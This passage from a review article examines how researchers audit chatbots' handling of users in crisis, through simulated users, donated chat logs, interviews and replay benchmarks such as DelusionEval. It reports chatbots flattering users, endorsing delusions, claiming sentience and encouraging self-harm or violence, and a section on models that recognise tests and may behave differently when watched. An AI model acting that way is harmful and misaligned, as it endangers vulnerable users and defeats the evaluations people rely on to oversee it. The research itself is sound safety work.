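Weilnhammer and colleagues got a better result for SIM-VAIL, with 27 clinicians rating its simulated messages 4.14 out of 5 on average. The clinicians saw one message and one reply at a time and were told not to mark a message down for mentioning things they had not seen. They therefore could not notice repetition across a conversation, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies, though the studies also used different simulators and raters.

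For SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues used clinicians' ratings to choose a simulator. They tried seven models, kept two, and had each play the teenager in the same five pairings of scenario and chatbot. Four clinicians rated the ten conversations without knowing which model had played the teenager. Of its 12 ratings, GPT-5.6 Terra received 7 "very realistic" and 5 "mostly realistic". GPT-5.4 Mini received 4 "very realistic", 7 "mostly realistic" and 1 "mixed". This is a reasonable way to choose between two simulators, but a difference of three ratings is little evidence of how closely the better one resembles a real teenager. The clinicians knew that every conversation was simulated, and no adolescents checked the replies.

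SAFE-Teen handled disclosure more strictly than the early VERA-MH. A second model checked whether the simulated teenager had disclosed as much as the scenario required, and if not, the simulator could try again up to three times. This makes the simulated teenager follow the clinicians' plan, but it cannot show that real teenagers disclose that way.

A language model may not be a good replacement for human raters in judging how closely simulated users resemble real people. In *PatientAct* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated simulated therapy clients on qualities such as realism, the pace of disclosure and the authenticity of their resistance. The LLM judge ranked the simulators differently than the people did.

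### Simulated and real users side by side

Researchers can also compare simulated and real users without raters, by counting what each group does. Most of this work is in customer service, where a volunteer can play the customer without risk.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated customer were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's messages. GPT-4o also wrote fewer short messages, 1.0 percent compared with 29.0 percent for people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a smaller politeness gap, with words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2 percent of simulated messages and 19.9 percent of human ones.

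This agreeableness affects scores. In the first of those studies, the systems under test completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, tolerated mistakes and never became truly frustrated. A simulated user in crisis who behaved this way would make risk easier to spot than it is with real people.

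The simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH were unrealistic. They wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs, thanked the chatbot profusely and put their state of mind between asterisks, like stage directions (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). The team added instructions on style and told the simulated users to leave once they expected nothing more of use. Many then left in apparent frustration. This looks more natural, but it resulted from the instruction, and it remains unknown when a real person would close the app.

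SIM-VAIL's simulated users, which are designed to elicit failures, have the opposite bias, so no single correction works for every audit. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions about how users respond would require more realistic simulators.

Evidence from mental health is thinner. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compares synthetic conversations with real ones from HOPE, a collection of counselling sessions. The two were similar in structure and average emotional tone. But the simulated patients' emotions stayed stable while those of real people shifted as they talked, and the synthetic text was more repetitive and expressed more uncertainty. People may well talk to a counsellor differently from how they type to a chatbot, so the comparison is indirect, but it is still relevant to audits that raise distress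 along a planned path. Aquilina and colleagues say that their three distress patterns are experimental controls and do not reproduce how real distress can rise and fall within a short time.

### Reacting to what the chatbot says

A simulated user's main advantage over a fixed script is that it can react, so the quality of its reactions matters more than its style. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests these reactions using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In each selected conversation, the user had stated a personal position and the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed it. The researchers compared the person's actual next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point.

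The study compared how much more often simulated and real users push back after a chatbot challenges them than after it endorses what they said. This difference isolates their reaction to the chatbot, because a simulator could push back about as often as people do on average and still ignore what the chatbot had just said. The main GPT simulator adjusted its pushback far less than people did and tended to repeat its request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to matching people.

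The main simulator's objections depended more on whether the chatbot was factually wrong than on whether it disagreed with the user, and the simulator sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. The study did not concern psychosis, but it raises a concern about simulated delusions. A person with a delusion defends a false belief, and a simulator that has the correct information might give that belief up too easily. Showing the simulator real examples did not fix the problem, but limiting what it could treat as known restored its reaction to disagreement.

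A carefully written persona does not guarantee that a simulated user will behave accordingly. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites a study of 25 language models by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which models' self-reported dispositions did not predict how they ranked on actual behaviour. A simulator could therefore describe itself as withdrawn and mistrustful, yet confide in the chatbot as soon as it receives a kind reply.

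### Borrowing from real cases and real posts

One way to make simulated users more realistic is to base them on documented cases of harm. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios. The simulated messages followed clinical models of how each condition worsens.

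The scenarios are based on failures that people have reported, but each variation moves them further from those reports, as the team concedes. The reported cases became known because they ended badly, so the method overrepresents conversations that go wrong.

A second approach is to have a model imitate real people's writing. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-nano five posts by a Reddit user and told it to continue in that person's style. They did this for 1,166 people who posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and for a comparison group. On a standard measure of word use, the simulated users' text correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with posts by the person being imitated, and at 0.61 to 0.70 with posts by a random similar person.

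The simulator had therefore captured only individual style. The posts date from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they could not show how the people who wrote them would answer a chatbot. The study's main finding, that delusion-related language increased over 34 turns when the simulated user came from one of those forums, depends on those answers.

*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) describes a stricter version. A language model cuts a Reddit post into pieces, and the researchers send them to the chatbot one at a time, keeping the poster's own words. The wording is genuine, but the simulated user cannot respond to the chatbot. Replaying shared conversations, which a later section covers, keeps the real wording and reactions up to the point where the new model answers.

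Other teams try to make the simulator itself less compliant. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), generated customer personas overlapped with human behaviour by an average of 79 percent across 19 features, compared with 56 percent for a basic simulator. People wrote about 9 words per message, the new personas 11 and the basic simulator 55. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), simulated therapy clients trained to resist help exposed weaknesses in counselling models that standard benchmarks may miss. These methods can reduce excessive agreeableness, but they don't establish how much people in crisis resist help, or when.

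VERA-MH now has 100 personas. Its team fixed the mix of risk levels, then assigned traits such as isolation and past suicidal thoughts randomly and independently. Clinicians checked the resulting list. Random assignment covers many combinations, but these traits tend to occur together in real people, so an average over the personas does not represent any real population.

### People in the user's role

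Since the 1960s, medical schools have trained actors and other laypeople, known as standardised patients, to present the same case in the same way to every student. The US medical licensing exam used them from 2004 to 2020. Researchers also send them unannounced to doctors who have agreed to see an actor at some point, to compare how different doctors handle the same complaint, including depression.

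Having people play patients from a script is useful because every doctor faces the same case. The case may still be unrealistic, since clinicians write the script. Even so, a person playing a suicidal user would get bored, take offence and lose patience without being told to, which a language model may not do.

Belli and colleagues rejected human role-players for VERA-MH on grounds of ethics, cost and scale. A recommended run of the benchmark takes 200 conversations of up to 30 turns for each chatbot, and actors would have to repeat the work whenever a company released a new model. The paper does not specify the ethical concerns, but strain on the performers is an obvious one. Some standardised patients who play emotionally demanding roles stay tired, tense or low afterwards, and training programmes often screen performers and help them step out of the role. Role-players testing a chatbot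 would also receive any harmful replies themselves. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians, who only had to read, access to mental health support and a debriefing.

Adults can also pose as younger users on a live product. Mock and colleagues cite an investigation by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, in which adult researchers used Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. This design tests the real app, including its safeguards, but the researchers still have to guess how a child would write.

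Unlike clinicians, people who have been through a crisis can judge whether a simulated message resembles what they typed, or left out, when no professional was reading. VERA-MH's developers sought comments from such people during a 60-day consultation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes tests on domestic abuse in which advocates who support survivors helped decide what a good answer should contain. Both groups helped shape the standard rather than play the user. Asking someone to re-enact their own suicidal crisis would be hard to justify when they could review transcripts instead.

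### Chatbots that recognise a test

Even with a perfect simulated user, a study could mislead if the chatbot detected the test and behaved differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from conventional tests as evaluations, depending on the category of test, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. For simulated deployments, which imitate ordinary use, the rate was at most 2.6 times that for real conversations. These results show that GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

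The research summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. One team found that when open-weight reasoning models mentioned a test, doing so had little effect on their behaviour. Another found that mentioning a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and a third found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

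A crisis audit that uses simulated users could make a chatbot seem either more or less careful than it is with real ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity tests of an Anthropic model, distinguishes between two suspicions a model may have. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, while a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may misbehave less. By analogy, a chatbot might be careless if it took a suicidal user for a fictional character, and unusually careful if it suspected a safety test.

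Researchers usually look for signs in the model's writing that it has recognized a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no SIM-VAIL conversation in which the chatbot identified the audit. That is mildly reassuring, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it.

### The API and the app

Some audits deliberately test the model without the rest of the product. VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies, not pop-ups, timers or handovers to a human, and it starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

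*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how models behaved in the ChatGPT app and through the API. The team wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracies, psychosis, mania and pseudoscience, and had the model Kimi K2 continue each conversation as the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into the app by hand, and the team ran the same procedure through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. The app version also referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did worse. OpenAI's documentation had presented these API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models, so it was reasonable to expect a close match. When the team retested one API version two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

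These models are now outdated, but newer ones show a similar discrepancy. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the APIs and apps of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, testing models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding the apps' presumed hidden instructions and changing the settings did not reliably close the gap. The benchmarks covered general ability, bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), not crises, so the size of the gap may be different in crisis conversations.

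Transluce found that recent apps were not generally safer than bare models. This is compatible with these results, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A test through the developer interface can therefore still mislead about a particular product. The effect of memory remains unsettled, since Wang and colleagues switched it off and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats. Memory could be the most important difference for someone who returns to the same chatbot every night for months.

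### What a realism rating leaves open

Clinicians judge whether a simulated message is realistic by comparing it with patients they have known, all of whom were talking to a professional. Someone alone with a chatbot may write in ways that clinicians rarely encounter, including the coded language that appears in real conversations. A persona can therefore convince every rater and still lack a cue that a chatbot would miss. Conversely, a stilted persona may draw the same reply as a real person.

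To find out whether simulated users predict how chatbots treat real ones, researchers would have to test the same chatbots with both and see whether the failure rates match, or at least rank the chatbots in the same order. The customer-service studies could make this comparison because people can safely play customers, but crisis researchers may not induce distress in people to do the same. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether VERA-MH's results hold for real conversations, and they propose scoring some to find out. Such conversations are already stored in users' chatbot accounts.

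## Conversations that users choose to share

Most chatbot users can download their old conversations and give them to researchers, a practice known as data donation. A shared log contains what a person in a real crisis typed and what the chatbot answered, so researchers don't have to judge whether a simulated user is realistic. The research does not cause the crisis, because the conversation happened before the researchers asked for it. The main weakness is selection bias, since people usually donate because something went wrong.

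Jared Moore moved from simulations to real logs, which led to the most detailed study of this kind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The logs came from the users or their relatives, who reported that the chatbot had done psychological harm. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over many messages.

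### From an account to a dataset

Ten of the 19 logs were official ChatGPT exports in JSON format, which record when each message was sent and which model replied. The other nine were PDFs, word-processor documents or a saved web page, and most of these did not record the model. Five people's logs contained only one conversation, while some others included nearly everything the participant had written to a chatbot.

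Even with a complete export, researchers must choose which messages to analyse. When a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT keeps both versions, so the exported conversation is a branching tree. Moore and colleagues followed the branch marked as current, or the deepest branch if none was marked. This produces one readable conversation but omits replies that the user saw and replaced. If someone regenerated a reply until the chatbot agreed with a delusion, only the reply that agreed would remain in the analysed text. The team also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which users don't see but which can influence replies.

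### Who came forward

The team collected logs through an IRB-approved online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. It advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories, and the journalists' reporting corroborated the events described in those logs. The Human Line Project provided other logs after removing identifying details.

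The Human Line Project began as a handful of people talking on Reddit. By January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), its support group had around 200 members, some recovering from their own spirals and others with a friend or relative who had been through one. Mills Rodrigo reports that its founder, Etienne Brisson, started collecting evidence of harm because he thought it was the best way to compel regulation. The archive covers 31 countries, but it includes more men than women, and most of its conversations are with ChatGPT.

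The research group, SPIRALS (Stanford Psychological Impact, Risk, And LLM Safety), invites the same kind of volunteer on its website by asking visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. Visitors can describe the experience without sharing a transcript, so the logs come from only some of the people who respond.

The team then excluded non-English logs, files it could not read and logs with no sign of delusions. The last exclusion guaranteed that all 19 remaining logs would show delusional thinking, so its presence in every log is not a finding. The few participants who gave their age were all between 30 and 55. The study therefore provides little evidence about teenagers, who have been central to some of the best-known lawsuits.

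The results also describe an earlier generation of models. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0 percent of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8 percent. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats too, but they had too little data to compare the two models.

### Coding 391,562 messages

There were too many messages to label by hand. Five members of the team first read samples from all the logs, and three logs in full, and drafted a list of behaviours to count. A psychiatrist on the team helped refine it. Over several rounds, the team reduced the original 53 codes to 28, each with a written definition and examples of messages that did and did not fit. Some codes apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person. Others apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to have feelings or discouraging self-harm.

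An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each relevant code. For most codes, a score of 7 was enough to count as a match. For codes about harm, the team required a 9, which reduces false positives but makes false negatives more likely.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers. For each code, they took ten messages that the judge had flagged and ten at random, and three people rated every message. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.566. Among the researchers, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.613. The judge therefore agreed with the researchers nearly as much as they agreed with each other, although neither figure is high.

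Agreement varied widely between codes. When the judge flagged a chatbot message as claiming sentience, the researchers agreed in 13 of 14 cases. When it flagged a message as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas, they agreed in only 4 of 13. The study's estimate that 37.5 percent of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance is therefore probably too high, while its estimate that 21.2 percent claimed or implied sentience is more reliable.

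Some codes are also debatable signs of harm. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages, but that category includes restating what the user said to show understanding, which counsellors do deliberately. The team does not claim that its codes can separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones, and readers cannot tell how unusual the 70 percent is without ordinary conversations coded the same way.

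### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message the judge had flagged under the two most sensitive user codes. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed false positives but could not find messages the judge had missed, since nobody reread the hundreds of thousands it had not flagged. The code for suicidal messages also required an explicit statement of present or future intent or desire, so it could miss hints and euphemisms. For both reasons, the count of 69 is best treated as a minimum.

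The team then checked the next three messages for particular chatbot behaviours. After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 percent of cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. These categories can overlap, because a chatbot might discourage self-harm in one reply and encourage it in the next.

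The percentages are slightly adjusted estimates. For a behaviour with a baseline probability *p* in any three-message window, the formula is:

estimate = (*s* + 2*p*) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of user messages and *s* is the number followed by the behaviour. The adjustment has little effect when *n* is large, but it keeps estimates based on very few cases from becoming extreme. With *n* = 69, the published figures match 47 cases in which the chatbot acknowledged feelings, 40 in which it discouraged self-harm or suggested help, and 7 in which it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

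Seven genuine cases would be serious, but the researchers hand-checked only the users' messages, not the replies. In the validation sample, they confirmed only three of the ten chatbot messages that the judge had flagged as facilitating self-harm. At that rate, about two of the seven would be genuine. The true number is probably higher, because a flagged reply is more likely to be genuine if it follows a confirmed suicidal message than if it is picked from anywhere in the logs. With only seven replies, someone could read them all to find out.

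The 56.4 percent also largely reflects how chatbots treated a few users, because only three of the 19 participants sent five or more messages that the study counted as suicidal. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in 99.7 percent of first replies from models they tested in September 2026. The difference between the two figures does not measure progress, because the models, the length of the conversations and the counting rules all differed.

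In the published version, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence after 33.3 percent of violent messages and discouraged it after 16.7 percent. The first preprint gives both 33.3 and 17 percent for encouraging or facilitating violence, probably because the figure for discouraging it was put in the wrong sentence. These numbers are even less certain than those on suicide, because only two participants sent five or more violent messages and the researchers confirmed only three of the ten replies the judge had flagged as facilitating violence.

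The preprint also gives two figures for how many of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, 15 and 19. The published version gives 15, which matches the number who sent at least five messages expressing it.

### What a group of harmed users cannot show

When users choose which conversations to share, selection bias can greatly distort the measured rate of harmful replies. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are suicidal and 50 of them get a harmful reply, a rate of 5 percent. Twenty of those 50 later share their logs, as do 20 of the other 950, perhaps because they were distressed for other reasons. Half of the 40 shared logs then contain a harmful reply, ten times the true rate. Other patterns of sharing would produce a different error, and researchers cannot determine its size from the shared logs alone.

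The same problem affects claims about what caused the harm. In all but one of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient. How strongly this suggests that such claims are dangerous depends on how often other users hear them. The table shows two imaginary populations of 10,000 heavy users, each with 100 people who develop delusions.

| | Claims of sentience are common | Claims of sentience are rare |
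|---|---|---|
| Users who heard the claim | 9,000 | 900 |
| Harmed users who heard it | 90 | 90 |
| Harmed users who did not hear it | 10 | 10 |
| Risk for those who heard it | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Risk for those who did not | 1 percent | 0.11 percent |
| Share of harmed users who heard it | 90 percent | 90 percent |

Hearing the claim makes no difference to the risk of delusions in the first population, but makes them about 90 times as likely in the second. A researcher who saw only the harmed users could not tell the two populations apart, because 90 percent of those users heard the claim in both. The researcher would also need to know how often the chatbot made the claim to people who came to no harm.

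Even data from the second population would not prove that the claim caused the delusions, because people who already suspected that the chatbot was conscious might have asked about it more often and so received the claim more often. There is some evidence of this kind of exchange in the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

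Moore and colleagues also asked whether some messages come before longer conversations. They fitted a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in conversation) + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more conversation tends to follow a message with the code than one without it at the same relative point. The remaining conversation tended to be more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. This is consistent with affection keeping people talking, but also with the most attached users having the longest conversations, because the model compares messages from different people as well as messages from the same person. Two participants' logs contain 48 percent of all the messages. The team widened its error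 margins to allow for repeated messages from the same people, but that does not remove differences between people.

A companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used logs from people who showed delusional thinking to model how influence between the user and the chatbot builds up and fades. One of the team's preprints, which Mills Rodrigo quotes, compares the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going, though the person may have more influence in the moment. Modeling influence this way is more informative than counting messages because it accounts for their order, but it cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

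Accounts for the public tend to present correlations as causes. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) states that spirals "led to ruined relationships and careers" and mentions a participant's suicide. In the paper itself, Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for longitudinal studies, which follow people over time.

Some of the people who did not come forward used a chatbot in a crisis and found it helpful. Others may still believe what the chatbot told them and see no harm to report, and some died without anyone thinking to look at their account. Leaving out the first group makes chatbots look worse than they are, while leaving out the other two may hide some of the worst outcomes. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not correct either error.

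### What interviews add to the logs

Chat logs don't show what happens in users' lives outside the app. To learn about this, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral involving AI, and reported the findings in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026). According to the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), participants came from an online community for people with this experience. The interviews began in November 2025, and each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. By April 2026 the team had recruited 15 people, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

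Participants described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Some had publicised work they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders about it or tried to patent it. They also recalled dismissing the concerns of people around them, including family. Such events might appear in a log, but only if the user told the chatbot about them.

The interviews also describe how spirals began. Over half of the nine people had started using chatbots for productivity or practical work, and later shifted towards emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory or project. This fits Brisson's estimate that few of the conversations he collects began with someone seeking therapy. A test in which the simulated user opens with a statement of distress therefore misses the weeks in which a person comes to trust the chatbot as a colleague.

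Logs and interviews can each correct some of the other's errors. Logs preserve the exact wording and order of messages, which people forget or reinterpret. Interviews can reveal whether someone believed what they typed or was writing fiction, which is hard to tell from text alone. Moore and colleagues had to revise the judge's instructions many times before it separated role-play from sincere statements.

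According to Moore and colleagues, many of their participants also gave interviews that matched the logs. This is good evidence that the events happened as described, but not that the experiences are typical, because the same people supplied both the interviews and the logs. Members of a support group may also come to describe their experiences in similar terms. One participant said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity", but may have reached that interpretation only afterwards. Yang and colleagues want clearer terms than "delusion" or "psychosis" for such varied experiences.

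### Consent after the crisis

Someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to make a sound decision about sharing intimate conversations. Asking afterwards largely avoids this problem and lets people judge whether some good might come of what happened to them. But a person who has recovered is then agreeing to expose what they wrote while unwell, often believing that nobody else would read it. Recovery may also be incomplete. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed said they were too productive with chatbots to stop using them.

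Complete exports also pose a problem because few donors can remember everything in them. The largest log in the study has 121,415 messages. Some data donation tools in social media research reduce this problem by processing the file on the donor's own device, showing what it contains and sending only what the donor approves. Doing this in a crisis study would give people more control, but they could also remove the messages the researchers most needed. Researchers could at least record how much each donor removed.

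Relatives sometimes decide whether to share the conversations of someone who has died. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have provided the end of that log. In *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Hepburn interviews the journalist Laura Reiley, whose family found a long ChatGPT log after her daughter's suicide because the daughter's best friend thought to look for it. A bereaved parent may have good reasons to share such a log, such as hoping to protect others. But the person who wrote it may have told the chatbot things because they did not want their family to know, and no one can now ask whether they would agree to share it. The US definition of a human subject covers only living people, so much depends on the judgement of the relatives and the researchers.

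The logs also describe other people who haven't agreed to be included. Users write about partners, children and colleagues, and one participant in the Stanford-led study told the chatbot what their own contacts had reported, as evidence against its claims. Donors can consent to sharing their own words, but they can't consent for the people they describe.

Removing names protects everyone to some extent. Moore and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft program, to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, which they replaced with invented ones. That was enough for the team's own analysis but not for giving excerpts to other researchers, who now use them to test newer models. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had eight people read the excerpts and remove what the program had missed. They also kept most excerpts to 20 messages or fewer because they could not reliably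 anonymise longer ones. Short excerpts are less useful for studying how a delusion gradually develops, which is one of the main reasons to study logs.

Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) requires researchers who want the excerpts to agree not to identify or contact anyone in them, combine them with other data in a way that could reveal identities, or pass them on. It limits their use to non-commercial research and acknowledges that other people may hold rights in the original transcripts.

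Such rules bind only the people who sign them, and anyone can read the preprint, which summarises what happened to each of the 19 participants and quotes phrases from their conversations. Some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, so a reader who remembers a story might recognise the person. Someone who chose to speak to a reporter may not mind being recognised, but a former partner mentioned in the same log did not make that choice.

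### Widening the sample

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to ask people for their logs without first asking whether a chatbot harmed them. A survey company could invite a general panel of chatbot users to donate their logs, which would give researchers good, bad and unremarkable conversations from the same population. Researchers could then calculate how often a chatbot claimed to be sentient among people who came to no harm, a figure missing from the table above.

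A study of donated conversations would need a large panel to capture enough crises. Ajmani (2025) cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, one week of logs from 1,000 donors would include one or two such people, and finding 100 would take about 67,000 donors. Logs covering a year would contain more cases, but the panel would still have to be large. People might also decline to donate because their logs contain a crisis. Researchers could estimate this bias by briefly surveying everyone on the panel about their mental health and chatbot use, then comparing those who donated with those who refused.

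An easier option is to recruit people because they have been in a crisis, whatever part the chatbot played in it. Microsoft's *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI* invites US adults with experience of suicide or self-harm, their own or that of someone they know. They must also have used chatbots for mental health support or know someone who has. The criteria don't require the chatbot to have done harm. A log study with similar criteria could include people who felt that a chatbot had helped them through a crisis, though it would still depend on volunteers and could not show how common such crises are.

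Patients in care could provide the medical information that the Stanford-led study lacks. For example, the case report *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he could protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use that might explain his condition. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

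Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The patient's history rules out some other explanations, but one case cannot establish whether chatbots have this effect. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and its early signs include sleeping less and throwing oneself into projects, so intensive chatbot use could have been a symptom as well as a cause.

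A larger study could examine this by comparing timestamps in patients' logs with the dates their symptoms began. It would need to include patients whose chatbot behaved well, and ideally similar people who never became ill. A clinic could also ask patients with bipolar disorder, while they are well, for permission to share their logs with researchers if they have a new episode. Researchers would then receive the logs whether or not the chatbot had played a part in the episode.

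## Replaying shared conversations to newer models

A donated log shows how one chatbot answered one person, and the company has often replaced that chatbot by the time researchers read the log. Researchers can replay the conversation to a newer model, giving it the opening part up to a message from the user, and score its reply. Moore and colleagues used this method in *DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, with logs from 18 of the 19 people in their earlier study.

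### How a replay works

The team cut the conversations into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each user message in a window, the tested model received the exact text from the start of the window through that message and wrote one reply. An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scored the reply from 0 to 10 for a single behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. Each test used the original transcript, so the model never received its own earlier replies.

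Suppose a window contains three user messages and a score of 7 or more counts as a match:

| Test | What the new model receives | Judge's score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first user message | 2 | No |
| 2 | The first user message, the original reply to it and the second user message | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | The first two exchanges as they originally happened and the third user message | 7 | Yes |

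Two of the three replies match, so the window's rate is 67 percent. The formula for all the windows together is:

*S* = (Σₕ Σᵤ *s*ₕᵤ) / (Σₕ *U*ₕ)

Here *s*ₕᵤ is 1 if the reply to user message *u* in window *h* is a match and 0 otherwise, and *U*ₕ is the number of user messages tested in that window. Longer windows therefore count for more. If a second window has ten user messages and one match, the combined rate is 3 out of 13, or 23 percent, while the average of the two windows' rates is 38 percent.

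The full test uses 589 different windows and covers 16 behaviours in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, attachment to the user, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. Each behaviour has a set of 20 to 50 windows. The sets for the most serious behaviours are small. The one for facilitating self-harm has only 21 windows, from five people. A standard run costs between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge, so researchers can afford to repeat it when a company releases a new model.

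### What the newer models did

All 16 models had lower rates than the original transcripts in the four groups of harmful behaviour. The rate of delusional content was 86.2 percent in the transcripts, 70.0 percent for Grok 4.20 and 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Some individual behaviours did not improve. For example, Grok 4.20 facilitated self-harm in 7.0 percent of tests, the same rate as in the transcripts.

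The delusional group is broad, so its percentages are easy to misread. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2 percent of the relevant tests and used metaphysical themes in 41.1 percent, but most people would worry much more about endorsing a delusion than about using metaphysical themes.

Newer models were not consistently better. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of endorsing delusions rose from 32.3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.1 percent compared with 59.8), but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed them more often than its predecessor (61.9 percent compared with 47.7).

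Model size was also a poor guide to delusional rates. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower rate than both the larger GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B also had a low rate, about 13 percent, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 percent of tests, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4.

The larger Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team found that this reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

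### Why GPT-4o looked better the second time

The team also replayed the windows to GPT-4o, which had written at least 64 percent of the original replies. Its delusional rate was 50.3 percent, compared with 86.2 percent in the transcripts. The way the team chose the windows would produce a gap even if the model had not changed, so the lower rate doesn't show that OpenAI had improved it.

For each behaviour, the team looked for windows in which an unusually large share of messages showed it, usually starting with the top tenth. Researchers then read these windows and kept those that clearly showed the behaviour. This is a sensible way to find difficult conversations, but it favours windows in which the chatbot happened to do worse than usual.

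If a chatbot has a 50 percent chance of giving a delusional reply to any message, about 55 of 1,000 ten-reply windows will contain eight or more delusional replies by chance. If researchers keep only those windows, the delusional rate in the original replies will be 82 percent. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate will fall to about 50 percent, because the windows were selected for a chance excess of delusional replies that the new replies won't share.

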